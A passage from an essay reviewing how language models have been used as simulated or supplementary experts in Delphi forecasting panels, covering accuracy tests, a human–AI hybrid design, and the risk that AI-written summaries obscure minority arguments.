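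Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy on one kind of question with known answers. The simulated panels predicted how often AI agents succeeded at sets of computer security tasks, after seeing other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by between 4.5 and 6.1 points on average, while averaging the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. This is better evidence of accuracy than most human Delphi studies provide. However, the panellists answered these questions only once, so the test does not show whether feedback helps. Predicting a score from similar scores is also easier than predicting how many criminals will take up a new tool.

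Other results are less encouraging. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models playing security experts often changed their answers when asked again and had little in common with human experts. It recommends using simulated experts to explore ideas, not to replace people. Lorenz and Fritz gave their models detailed briefing material, including baseline figures for the ransomware questions, which may partly explain why those models matched human experts better. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests using simulated experts in a structured process such as Delphi, but says that checking them against real outcomes is an unresolved challenge. It adds that human experts are also an uncertain standard because they disagree so much on these topics.

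### The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi

*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) describes a design from Google that relies mainly on human experts. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) gathers published evidence and answers the questionnaire as an extra respondent. Six senior experts rate each item and justify every rating. A human facilitator writes the questions with the model's help, compares the reasons and decides what the panel has agreed on.

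Speed and Metwally tested the design in three phases. In the first, they used Gemini to try to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert statements on subjects such as concussion and back pain, from only the evidence available before each one. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions in the results section, but on 84 per cent of 32 in the discussion. All six statements were older than the model, so its training data may have included their conclusions. Telling it to use only earlier evidence would not undo the effect of that training.

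The second phase compared Gemini's answers with those of six sleep specialists on 20 statements about insomnia. Gemini's answers matched the majority view on 19. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping drugs. The specialists were cautious because long-term data were lacking, while Gemini's answer endorsed the drugs without reservation. The specialists also gave reasons based on experience and practical constraints, which Gemini's answers never included.

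In the third phase, panels of four coaches and two academics answered questions about endurance and strength training. Speed and Metwally report consensus on 92 per cent of the endurance items. For strength training, they sorted all 159 items into some category of consensus, but only 60 had at least 75 per cent agreement and clearly shared reasons. Another 94 were "conditional" consensus, meaning that the ratings varied but the facilitator judged that the reasons could be reconciled. For example, a coach who approves of training to exhaustion and one who disapproves may both accept it for experienced athletes. Finding such agreement is useful, but counting it as consensus makes the consensus rate depend heavily on one facilitator's reading of the comments.

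The study therefore measured success by agreement with experts, the share of items that reached consensus, and whether the sixth expert added any new reasoning. None of these shows whether the advice works. The sixth expert added nothing important, which Speed and Metwally take as evidence that six were enough, but a physiotherapist or a sports psychologist might have raised something that no coach had. Less experienced participants often disagreed with the senior panel, and many of their comments were vague. But the study judged their reasoning partly by how closely it matched the seniors', and that standard would also count against a good argument from outside the group.

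The second and third phases had only one round, so they can't show whether the experts would change their minds after seeing Gemini's answers, or whether they would defer to a confident model.

### AI-written summaries and minority arguments

In the AI risk study, panellists saw a summary headed "AI-Generated Summary of Expert Comments", with the original comments below it. One published example condenses 12 comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals. Most of it covers experts who expected serious harm or doubted that current safeguards would work. It ends with the opposing view that AI has no goals of its own, partly in a panellist's words. The summary kept this minority argument, but readers could not tell from "some argue" how many panellists held that view.

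A summary can also keep a minority's conclusion but lose the reason for it. For the invented taxi panel, a model might write that most panellists expect falling costs to make driverless taxis more common, though some see legal obstacles. That summary would be accurate but would leave out the lawyer's point that a car with a remote supervisor is not driverless. The facilitator would then have no reason to clarify the question.

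In their ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz asked panellists for the average ransom. The briefing sheet gave 30 per cent as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as their average payment. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but four of the five Claude Opus panellists included those who pay nothing, which gave a starting figure of $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000. The simulated facilitator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher. The fifth panellist then cut its answer to $275,000, on the grounds that it was an outlier and should moderate its estimate.

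One simulated panellist abandoned the correct reading because it was in the minority. The corresponding panellist on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and explained that the others had probably mixed up the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. The first panellist's switch contradicts the claim in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* that the bandwagon effect is negligible among simulated panellists because none has a stronger personality than the others.

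The $165,000 never appeared in the Claude Opus panel's written rationales, so showing the original comments would not have helped that panel. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' longer reasoning records. When they reworded the question, every panellist's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6 per cent of $550,000. Testing a questionnaire on a simulated panel may therefore be worthwhile even if the facilitator discards all its forecasts, because it can reveal an ambiguous question before human experts spend time on it.

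For human panels, showing the comments with the summary is still a sensible safeguard, because panellists can check whether the summary is fair to them. Saeri and colleagues also reviewed the AI-assisted material themselves. But their panellists rated about eight risks each, and a busy panellist may read eight summaries and few of the comments. Facilitators could put verbatim reasons from the panellists furthest from the median above the summary, state how many people hold each view, and let dissenters correct how the summary describes their argument before it goes out.

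Human facilitators write bad summaries too, so facilitators should compare AI-written summaries with realistic alternatives. They could randomly assign panellists to receive either the comments alone or the comments with an AI-written summary, then count how many panellists in the minority change their answers in each group. Saeri and colleagues gave panellists both the comments and a summary, so their study cannot show what effect the summaries had.
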